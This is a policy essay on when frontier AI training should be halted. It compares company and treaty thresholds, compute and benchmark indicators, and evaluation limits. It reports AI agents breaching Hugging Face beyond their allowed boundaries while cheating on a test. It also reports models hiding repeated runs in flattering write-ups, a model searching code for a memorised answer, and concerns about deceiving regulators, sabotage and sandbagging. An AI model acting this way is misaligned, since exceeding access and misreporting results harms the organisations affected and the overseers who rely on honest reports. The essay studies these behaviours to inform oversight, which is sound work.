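OpenAI's top cybersecurity level, Critical, has the most demanding published definition. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can, with no human intervention, find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. A model is also Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets". The fear is that such a model could attack well-defended systems at a speed and scale that human attackers could not manage.

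In this case the model must have the ability itself. If a model finds the flaw and writes the exploit, but an expert has to tell it twice that it is on the wrong track, it fails a strict reading of the first test, even though that expert could now do far more damage than before. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a forthcoming model, Astra, met the Critical threshold, meaning that it could do such work "without a person guiding each step". A model that needs guidance at a few steps fits that explanation but not the definition.

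"Many" is also vague. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working exploits for them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). Two products are not obviously "many", though OpenAI also ran automated tests. A company that wants to be careful can interpret its own rule broadly, but if the same finding would idle every frontier data centre in two countries, State B's lawyers will want a specific number.

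The Beijing line is based on how much damage a system can do rather than how skilled it is. It forbids systems that can "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". A fairly weak model might qualify if it could spread ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, through old, unpatched flaws in hospital systems, without discovering any new ones. OpenAI's definition would not cover that model. It is hard to call either wording wrong, since OpenAI's focuses on the technical frontier and the Beijing line on harm to victims.

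Cyber ability has also grown quickly. Axios reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 on an exercise in which models break into practice systems, and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. The Critical finding for Astra came ten months later. Two governments that began negotiating the meaning of "many" when the score was 27% would have had about a year to agree before that finding.

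### Deceiving or evading overseers

IDAIS proposed that no AI should be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other red lines. Enforcing those lines depends on this one, because regulators can't trust a finding if the model can fake the evidence behind it.

The wording does not require the model to intend anything. InfoQ reports that Astra's safety documentation describes a substantial decline in how well people can monitor the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Overseers understand such a model less well and may misjudge what it can do. If that counts as causing them to misunderstand, an opaque but honest model could meet the trigger. If only deliberate deception counts, someone has to establish what the model was trying to do. The word "consistently" adds another problem, since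 a model may need to deceive its testers only once, at the right moment.

Anthropic's nearest threshold concerns sabotage. It applies to AI systems that are "highly relied on and have extensive access to sensitive assets" and have a moderate ability to act independently and covertly. It also requires that they could plausibly use this position to make a later global catastrophe much more likely, in a way nobody could reverse. Anthropic gives the example of AI used inside an AI company, where it might tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

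Reliance and access depend on how people use a model, so a model could cross this threshold when its developer gives it wider permissions, months after training ended. Halting everyone's training would be a strange response, because taking the permissions away would be quicker and would deal with the problem.

#### Ability and tendency

Deception also requires a choice between what a model can do and what it tends to do, which the other triggers mostly don't. The distinction hardly matters for weapons, because the user supplies the bad intention, but it matters a great deal if the fear is that AI will act against everyone's wishes. The Beijing line on power seeking is about behaviour: no AI should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". A model that could do so but never does would not cross that line.

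The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July involved both ability and propensity. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company was running the models with reduced safeguards so that testers could see the models' full cyber abilities. Nobody told the models to target Hugging Face, but they went past the intended boundaries. A test of ability would have recorded that they could break in, but only the incident showed that they would do so without being asked.

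Tendencies are still a weaker basis for a trigger than abilities, because they can change with the instructions a model receives or with a little further training. A developer could correct the behaviour in one model and declare the condition no longer met. Abilities are harder to remove. Anthropic's recommendations on sabotage suggest a sensible way to use both. While models are weak, a developer can argue that they lack the ability to do irreversible harm. Once that argument fails, the developer needs monitoring, restrictions and evidence that the models lack the *propensity* to deceive. A and B could do something similar by halting on ability and letting evidence about tendencies count towards release.

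### What happens when a model meets a threshold

| Capability | Source | Condition, in brief | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Anthropic, 2026 | Replaces all research staff, or doubles the rate of AI progress | Safeguards and published risk reports; a stop to training only in certain competitive situations |
| Copying itself | IDAIS, 2024 | Copies or improves itself without human approval and assistance | No development or release |
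| Known types of weapon | Anthropic, 2026 | Significantly helps people with basic technical training | Safeguards |
| New types of weapon | Anthropic, 2026 | Replaces scarce specialists for a well-funded team | Safeguards over a wider range of uses |
| Biological and chemical, "High" | OpenAI, 2025 | Reaches the second-highest level of risk | No release until safeguards are ready |
| Cyberattack, "Critical" | OpenAI, 2026 | Builds zero-day exploits for many hardened systems, or plans and runs novel attacks | Safeguards during development as well as before release |
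| Cyberattack | IDAIS, 2024 | Causes serious losses autonomously | No development or release |
| Deception | IDAIS, 2024 | Consistently misleads designers or regulators about the other lines | No development or release |
| Sabotage | Anthropic, 2026 | Has the access and ability to make a later catastrophe much likelier | Monitoring and published risk reports |

The scientists proposed the strictest consequences but had no power to impose them, and the companies that have this power mostly promise safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three categories of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI cannot release a model rated High until it has reduced the risk, and a model rated Critical also needs protections during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that version, points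 out that the company had not yet worked out how it would respond to a Critical rating.

Google DeepMind's 2024 framework likewise let the company choose its response case by case, so it did not guarantee a pause. According to Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer, if a model reached a warning level before protections were ready, the company would either pause further deployment or development, or take extra measures such as more precise tests.

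Anthropic's commitments were once firmer. Its first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still allowed it to deploy or store a model past a threshold only with the required safeguards. The company now commits to delay in two situations, both involving a model that meets the AI research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

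Neither commitment covers a race in which two companies are level and neither trusts the other's precautions, which is the situation that makes people want a conditional halt. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and openly explains that it doesn't commit to more because stopping alone would leave careless developers to set the pace. That is a reasonable worry for one company, and stating it comes close to admitting that a company policy cannot achieve what an agreement could.

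### Mythos and Astra

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from the first half of 2026, is the clearest example of a model that passed what many people would call a dangerous threshold without any general halt. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and that models like it could disrupt finance, critical infrastructure and national security. A cyber trigger in a treaty would be meant to catch this sort of model.

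Yet Anthropic's own policy had no cyber threshold for Mythos to cross. The July revision, which came out after Amodei's essay, still has none. The policy covers only the gravest risks, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and Anthropic may think cyberattacks fall short of that. But in his essay Amodei, the company's chief executive, puts cybersecurity first among four areas in which he wants the law to require outside testing and let the government block a model's release.

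Mythos might have met the published wording of the Beijing line. An advocate of halting could argue that a model with the potential to disrupt the financial sector is plainly able to cause serious losses. A sceptic could reply that the line covers attacks "resulting in" losses that the model carries out autonomously, which is different from a potential for disruption when hackers use the model. OpenAI's Critical definition avoids this dispute about damage, but whether Mythos met it would depend on how many hardened systems the model could break into and how much help it needed.

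OpenAI's response to Astra is an example of a cyber threshold in use. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities and was pausing internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company attributed these steps to the Hugging Face breach as well as to Astra. Monitoring alone used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

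OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released Astra the same month. OpenAI (2026) calls Astra "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed" in the accompanying safety documentation.

The written threshold did make a difference. Within weeks, OpenAI slowed its own training, at real expense, over a model that had not yet hurt anyone. But the rule required safeguards, so the release could go ahead once OpenAI judged that it had them, and no competitor had to do anything. No written condition covered Mythos, and the one that covered Astra did not require every developer to halt once a model was found to meet it.

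It is less clear that a halt would have been the right response. OpenAI argues that there is now a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can help people find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. If so, stopping all frontier training over a cyber finding would delay better defensive models while leaving the existing attacking ones in use. The argument would carry little weight for a model that designs new pathogens, because people can't be protected from a pathogen as quickly as software can be patched. An agreement could reasonably treat cyber ability as a warning that triggers inspections and security rules, and reserve the general halt for automated AI research, because there the danger comes from further training itself.

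That would still not cover abilities nobody has listed. Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take, so laws written then might have missed the ones that mattered most. IDAIS called its own list non-exhaustive for a similar reason. A and B could add a clause covering any ability of comparable danger, which would cover an unexpected case like Mythos, but they would then be arguing about what "comparable" means just when they had to decide whether to halt.

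## Indirect indicators: compute, speed of progress and incidents

An agreement can avoid some of these arguments about wording by using a trigger other than the capability itself. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) rejects dangerous-capability evaluations as the main trigger because they miss dangers that nobody has foreseen. It proposes blocking training runs above a set amount of compute, because inspectors can measure compute before the model exists. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) warns that by the time people agree that AI has fully automated coding, it may already have passed more dangerous milestones.

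An indirect indicator is something people use to infer a capability that is harder to measure. Proposals and company policies use at least six: training compute, a combined score on many tests, the share of AI research done by AI, the speed of progress, an estimated level of risk, and an actual incident.

### Wagman's warning signs

Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, used to chair Israel's authority against money laundering. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two governments don't need trust or shared values to cooperate, because neither gains from a catastrophe. They should agree in advance on signs that a dangerous capability is approaching, and on which development steps will slow or stop when the signs appear. Wagman suggests five:

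- rapid growth in how much AI research AI does autonomously
- increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations
- sharp movement towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities
- unusual increases in the use of compute, which suggest aggressive scaling
- development practices that substantially reduce what humans can see of increasingly autonomous systems

The parties would halt training when these signs show a dangerous capability approaching "faster than safeguards can keep up". This has an advantage over waiting for the capability, because they would act before any model has it. But applying the rule means comparing how fast capabilities and safeguards improve, and nobody has a good measure for safeguards. The parties would also have to define "rapid", "sharp" and "unusual" numerically before the rule could bind anyone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario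 Analysis* (2026) concludes that the field still lacks real-time indicators that would give early warning of rapid capability gains. Two governments could probably accept Wagman's list within weeks and then spend much longer working out how to measure the items on it.

### Training compute

Compute gives the earliest warning of the six indicators, because a company must secure chips and electricity before a training run starts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used in the largest runs grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, companies would reach a limit of ten times today's largest run in about 17 months, so governments would have a rough date to prepare for.

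The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review differ by a factor of 10,000 on how much compute should trigger special rules, from 10²¹ FLOP (Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil) to 10²⁵ FLOP (the campaign group PauseAI).

Any compute limit the parties choose will permit more capable models as training becomes more efficient. Suppose they set a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP and efficiency doubles each year. After three years, training is 8 times as efficient, so a company can stay within the limit and train a model that would have needed 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the parties signed. To keep the limit as strict as it was at signing, they would have to lower it to 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

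The true rate is probably faster than doubling every year. In February 2026, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gave a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the answer is between twofold and fiftyfold. Its author, Anson Ho, admits that his guess might change from one day to the next. The data are thin because companies rarely publish how much compute they use. Epoch AI's earlier *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimated about sixfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a much higher figure for developers who are catching up to a level that others have already reached. This figure matters because those developers would have to obey a halt too.

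| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | What 10²⁵ FLOP buys after three years, in today's FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | Illustration above | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| 6× | Epoch AI, earlier analysis | 2.2 × 10²⁷ |
| 10× | Epoch AI, best guess in 2026 | 10²⁸ |
| 60× | MIRI, catching up | 2.2 × 10³⁰ |

Regular revision helps if it is frequent enough. On Epoch AI's best guess, the limit would drift tenfold between the yearly meetings Miotti and Wasil propose. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months, which would keep the drift to roughly 50%. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that whenever a model reaches a known level on a broad set of tests with less compute than before, regulators lower the limit to match.

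A halt might itself slow gains in algorithmic efficiency. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the improvement between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. In one comparison, a modern design was about 6 times as efficient as an older one at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern holds, developers who cannot train larger models will also find fewer efficiency gains. However, Ho points out that the paper extrapolates a long way, from experiments of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP to conclusions about training runs of 10²³.

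Compute can also be misleading when comparing models from the same company. GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model. Yet the improvement was about as large as a typical year of progress at the frontier. A trigger based on compute alone would have rated GPT-5 as less dangerous than GPT-4.5.

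### Combined benchmark scores

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, into one number. Epoch AI estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare models that were tested on different but overlapping sets of benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

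The index reflects improvements in algorithms and data, which a count of compute misses. It is available later than the compute count because testers need a model to test, though auditors inside a company could calculate it before the model's release.

Suppose states A and B set their trigger at an ECI of 165 to catch models that can automate AI research. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, so only Astra would have met the condition. But on software engineering, which is closer to AI research than most of what the index covers, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. A highly specialised model can also score low overall despite being very capable in its field, so the index would be a poor way to detect a dangerous system built only for biology.

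The score is also imprecise. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, with an uncertainty range from about 151.5 to 158.4. A model's score can change when Epoch AI adds results for other models, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records that the group changed its statistical method in November 2026. A and B would have to freeze one version of the index, which new models would eventually outgrow, or define their trigger relative to a named model.

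Lifland and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project in August, propose a use for such scores that tolerates some error. Each company, starting with those in America, would devote at least 70% of its compute to running models for outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, publishing the results and most of the code. About 5% would remain for making models more capable. Auditors would track the companies' internal models with the ECI or something similar, perhaps weighted towards risky abilities such as AI research, and the government would adjust the minimums in response. If scores rose too quickly, it could raise the customers' minimum share to 72%, for example, leaving 3% for capabilities.

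With this method, an error of a few points changes a percentage instead of halting an industry. Companies might train their models to do badly on the tests, but Lifland and colleagues think auditors could usually detect this by giving a model extra training on AI research tasks and checking the company's work for signs of coaching. They acknowledge, however, that if the percentages stay constant, most of the extra time comes while models are still relatively weak, when it is least valuable. To avoid this, the government would have to keep tightening the limits just as the models were becoming more valuable.

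### The share of AI research done by AI

A and B fear automated AI research, so they could measure how much of it AI already does. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). By August, it also "led" 26% of the company's research and development, a figure cited in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects and approves the work.

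Such figures start to change long before full automation, but they are hard to interpret. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If humans had kept writing as much as before, AI would account for 87.5% of the new total without having replaced any human work. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, adds that eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research. Kwa still estimates that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output at Anthropic, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

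Asking the researchers directly isn't much better. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey on automation, partly because people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also thought the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) recommends tracking several measures together, including how researchers spend their time, how companies divide research spending between people and equipment, and how often AI systems subvert the work.

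Anthropic and OpenAI both publish some metrics of this kind, but Bodkin and colleagues note that neither company has proposed a level at which the metrics would trigger limits. Bodkin and colleagues suggest auditing how well people understand the work. An independent auditor would pick an important experiment or change, and the people responsible would have to explain it without AI assistance. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. This would be a very small conditional halt, and it would give Wagman's fifth sign a concrete test. However, the audit measures lost oversight, and a team that fully understood its work could still build a dangerous model.

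### Speed of progress

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold of this type, a doubling of AI progress. SiliconANGLE reported that in August 2026 the company judged that the doubling had not happened, but was less confident of this than before.

A change in speed takes time to confirm. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds, from data that run to at least November 2025, that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. In those 19 months, AI made as much progress as it would have made in about three years at the old rate. A halt that required evidence this solid would have come after much of the acceleration it was meant to prevent.

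Reacting sooner means relying on very little data. *Over eight months of progress in two* treats Claude Mythos Preview's jump in ability as the possible start of a faster trend. Todd cautions in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that one striking result may come from an unusually large increase in training compute that developers cannot sustain.

A more basic problem is that whether progress has sped up depends on the scale used. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a human. At that rate, if the ECI rises by a steady 10 points a year, the time horizon quadruples each year, perhaps from 1 hour to 4 and then to 16. The yearly gain stays constant on the ECI, but the yearly gain in time horizon grows from 3 hours to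 12. A and B could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree on whether the pace had doubled. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that neither scale is the right one, which leaves the choice to negotiators.

### An estimated level of risk

These measurements are all proxies for risk, so an agreement could instead limit risk directly. Lifland and colleagues consider this the best system in principle. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk from each company over the coming period, and the government might require that estimate to stay below, say, a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. Three companies at that limit for 17 months would create a combined risk of about 40%. The group thinks the United States could achieve roughly that level by acting alone while staying ahead of China.

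Unlike a compute limit, an estimate like this can take future developments and good safeguards into account. But it depends heavily on the assessors' judgement. Companies will press assessors for lower numbers, and a government could use a high number to punish a company it dislikes.

Anthropic already publishes a risk rating in words. In August it raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In this case the rating gave no earlier warning than the incidents did. Anthropic commits to delay development in two situations, and neither depends on this rating.

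### The Hugging Face incident as a trigger

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July offers a way to check whether an event could start a halt. The AI agents involved broke in to look for answers to a test of their cyber abilities. Most of the test problems they discussed with one another were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the main dates:

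- **26 May:** an agent gained unintended internet access during training. A team at OpenAI noticed some disallowed access late that month, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know how serious it was.
- **10 to 12 July:** agents obtained access to Hugging Face and spread through its systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack.
- **19 July:** OpenAI's monitoring detected suspicious activity, which staff connected to Hugging Face the next day.
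- **21 July:** OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.
- **26 August:** OpenAI published a full technical report.

If the two states had agreed to halt when an AI system breaks into another organisation without human instruction, they could not have acted before 20 July, eight weeks after the first unintended internet access. Even then they would have known little about the attack. Hugging Face had attributed it to unknown AI agents, and three days after OpenAI's announcement neither company had given the exact date of the attack, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, another research group, published an independent analysis in August, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

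An incident has one great advantage over a test as evidence, which is that the model has already acted in the real world, so nobody has to argue about whether the conditions were realistic. OpenAI itself called the breach a "warning shot", but it was partly luck that the warning came before a catastrophe. If the first serious incident is a pandemic or an AI system that nobody can shut down, a halt on training will come too late.

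The parties would also have to decide what counts as an incident. A threshold in deaths or dollars would have missed the breach, which hurt nobody and did little economic damage. A threshold based on behaviour could catch it, but the breach began as cheating on a test, and most such cheating is a simple shortcut, like finding the answer on a public website. The rule would need to distinguish such shortcuts from breaking into someone else's computers.

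If the halt applied to everyone, State B could fairly object that OpenAI found its own training had reinforced some of the cheating, so companies that trained their models differently should not have to stop. OpenAI would presumably answer that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon have comparable abilities. That supports inspecting those models quickly, but it is a weaker reason to assume they would behave the same way.

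An incident trigger may also discourage companies from looking for incidents. OpenAI discovered its role through its own monitoring, and a company with poor monitoring would have had nothing to report. A and B could reduce this problem by punishing concealment heavily. They could also require companies to report near misses, such as the internet access in May, and usually respond with an inspection.

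### Requiring both or accepting either

Each indicator makes enough mistakes that A and B might want to use two. Say that each one misses 20% of dangerous models and gives a false alarm for 10% of harmless ones, and that their mistakes are unrelated. These are illustrative figures, but they show how much depends on the rule for combining them:

| Rule | Dangerous models missed | False alarms among harmless models |
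|---|---|---|
| One indicator alone | 20% | 10% |
| Both required | 36% | 1% |
| Either is enough | 4% | 19% |

In practice, indicators are often wrong at the same time. An ECI score and a speed of progress calculated from ECI scores will both be wrong if companies train their models to do well on benchmarks, so requiring both to trigger a halt adds little protection against false alarms. Compute counted by inspectors and incidents reported by victims make a better pair, because they come from different people and fail for different reasons.

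Requiring both indicators to cross their thresholds before a halt also makes evasion easier, since a company only has to keep one of them below its threshold. If either indicator is enough, the company has to hide both, but a rival or a faulty measurement can then stop everyone's training by triggering just one.

By late July 2026 there had been a serious incident, yet in August Anthropic still judged that the pace of progress had not doubled. An agreement that required both a serious incident and a doubling would have let training continue, while one that required only either of them would have stopped it. People who think July was the time to stop should prefer the second rule, but they would also have to accept halts over incidents that turn out to reflect one company's mistakes.

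Requiring both indicators adds fewer missed dangers if one indicator is deliberately easy to meet. Suppose 95% of dangerous models and half of harmless ones exceed a low compute limit, and testers examine only those models, again missing 20% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagging 10% of the harmless ones. False alarms fall from 10% to 5%, while missed dangers rise only from 20% to 24%. The extra four points are dangerous models trained below the compute limit, and their number will grow as training becomes more efficient unless the parties keep lowering the limit.

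## How far tests can show that a capability is present or absent

The error rates in the last example are illustrative, and nobody knows the true rates for a real dangerous-capability evaluation. Testers know how many tasks a model completed, but to justify a halt they need to know what the model could do, or help other people do, outside the test.

Suppose testers in State B give a new model 50 problems about growing viruses in a laboratory, and it solves 40. Before they can conclude that it would help a science graduate make a weapon, they have to accept several further claims:

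- The score reflects skill. The model had not seen the problems in training, and it did not cheat.
- The score is close to the model's best. Better instructions, more time or extra training would not have raised it much.
- The model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere.
- Solving these problems takes roughly the same abilities as causing the harm.
- The result will last, because nobody will soon give the model tools that change what it can do.

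A test score is too high if the model memorized the answers, and too low if the testers drew out only part of its ability or someone later builds better tools for the model. A badly chosen task can cause either error.

A conditional halt also depends on what people infer when a model fails a capability test, since training then continues. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies two premises that safety cases often use. One is that a model that does not show a capability in evaluations probably cannot do harm with it. The other is that evaluators will see weaker precursor abilities before dangerous ones appear.

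### Biology and the trouble with easy tests

By 2024, AI models scored in the top 1% of entrants to the Biology Olympiad. Some people thought this meant the models could soon coach terrorists, while others thought it showed only that they could repeat what anyone can find on Google. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (Righetti 2024) describes a series of harder tests that bear on this disagreement. The British government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), had experts write questions that a search engine could not answer. Models did about as well as biology PhD students who had an hour for each question and could look up anything, but these were still questions on paper. Future House, a startup, tested whether models could work out why a laboratory procedure had gone wrong, and the models did much worse than PhD researchers.

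A later model might pass that test too. A sceptic could then say that a novice wouldn't know what to ask, or would contaminate the samples. Only a failed test is informative, which Righetti calls a "weird one-directionality". Karnofsky saw the same problem in biology quizzes. Righetti feared that by 2025 or 2026 models would match experts on every existing test, but decision-makers would still find the evidence too weak to justify anything as costly as a pause.

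After testing more than 30 models, AISI concluded in December 2025 that the models far surpassed PhD-level experts in aspects of chemistry and biology, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). That result compares models with experts, but a weapons trigger depends on how much a model helps a novice.

Some invented numbers show how much the difficulty of a test matters. Say that before any testing there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous:

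| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy quiz | 95% | 60% | 40% | 5% |
| Easy quiz, poor elicitation | 50% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Demanding trial | 70% | 2% | 94% | 12% |

As Righetti describes, a model's failure on the easy quiz is reassuring, while a pass barely changes anyone's mind. If elicitation is poor, the quiz is not much use for showing either that a capability is present or that it is absent. Righetti mentions in a footnote that the human experts in the Future House study could use tools and the models could not, so even that apparently reassuring result may have understated what the models could do.

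Righetti proposes starting with a test that would convince a sceptic, similar to the trial with a harmless pathogen in Karnofsky's primer. A large group of non-experts would each get $50,000, a secure room equipped like a garage laboratory, and perhaps three months to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have an AI mentor and the other half only the internet. The test would answer most of the sceptic's objections because participants would have to buy the equipment and learn the manual skills themselves. It was far more ambitious than anything AI companies had announced at the time.

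A trial would still need many people to detect a small effect. The graduate in the earlier example had a 1% chance of success without the model and a 3% chance with it. With 100 people in each group, the most likely result is about one success against three, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven more than half the time even if the model made no difference. The trial would need about 765 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. At $50,000 per person, it would cost roughly $76 million. A bigger effect would be much cheaper to detect, so an affordable trial can show that a model helps novices a lot but can't rule out that it helps them a little.

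The governments would also have to agree in advance on what test result would trigger a halt. Righetti asks whether 5% of novices succeeding would be frightening enough to justify drastic action, or whether it would take 50%. In an earlier study, OpenAI treated a score of 8 out of 10 on written tasks as a sign of increased concern, but admitted that it had chosen the number fairly arbitrarily.

Trials can also take too long to keep up with new models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and its successor in mid-November, so a three-month trial that began on Astra's release day would have ended after the successor was on sale. The result would apply only to novices, whereas Anthropic's higher weapons threshold concerns a well-funded team of recent PhDs, who might gain a great deal from a model whose answers a beginner can't follow.

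### Getting a model to do its best

Showing that a model can do something is easier than showing that it can't, because testers try only a few of the millions of conditions that users will try. In *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, a talk about tests developed at Anthropic, Duvenaud (2024) described the aim as making the case that a model will not be dangerous under a wide variety of conditions, and called this "a really hard claim to support".

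Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, gave an early example of how large the gap between scores can be. A 2023 model had scored 2% on one set of tests for finding and exploiting memory errors in software. Righetti notes that a newer model scored 71% using Naptime, a set of tools the team had built. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the tools from that of the newer model. Either way, a government relying on the 2% score would soon have been badly wrong.

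Extra training can also bring out an ability. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* argues that companies underestimate the risk because they rarely test versions trained to show how capable a model can become at one dangerous task, such as designing a new bioweapon. OpenAI was the only company that had committed to doing this, and there was limited evidence that it had followed through. The lack of such tests matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. AISI tested two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found them about as good at cybersecurity as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier.

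When a model fails a test used for a conditional halt, the result should come with a description of how hard the testers tried to draw out the capability, including what tools and how much computing power the model had, how many attempts it got, and whether anybody trained it for the task. The result should also expire, because a developer may later find a much better way to use the same model without training a new one. The old result would then be weak evidence of what the model can't do.

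### Two tests of AI research

States A and B are worried about AI that can do the work of a typical frontier AI researcher unaided. This capability is hard to test because much of that work has no answer key. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used expert review instead. They gave AI agents the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public, then asked the papers' authors to grade the agents' work as if reviewing it for a leading conference. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, rented chips and web access.

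The agents did all the engineering, including reviewing the literature, running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing machines. This surprised the project's collaborators, since 9 of the 11 had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. But the research was poor, and the authors scored the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents began with sensible ideas, close to the authors' own, but abandoned them after small, unconvincing experiments. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Neither used half its budget. When AI reviewers rejected their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats.

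Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Weak elicitation is a less likely explanation, because Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same failures.

In a narrower test, Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

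Both models wrote up better results than this. They repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups played down or left out the repeats. Testers who trusted the write-ups would have recorded two successes, which could have caused a false alarm under a treaty. Epoch AI's staff caught the problem by checking the work in detail, which takes time and people who understand the subject.

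The test also went out of date quickly. Before Epoch AI had finished writing it up, companies released newer models whose training data probably included the human paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, but it searched the code it had been given for the abbreviated name of the published method, and Owen and Bye attributed its result mostly to memory. Even so, none of the newer models fully matched the paper, which suggests that carrying out a research idea is still hard for models, as well as coming up with one.

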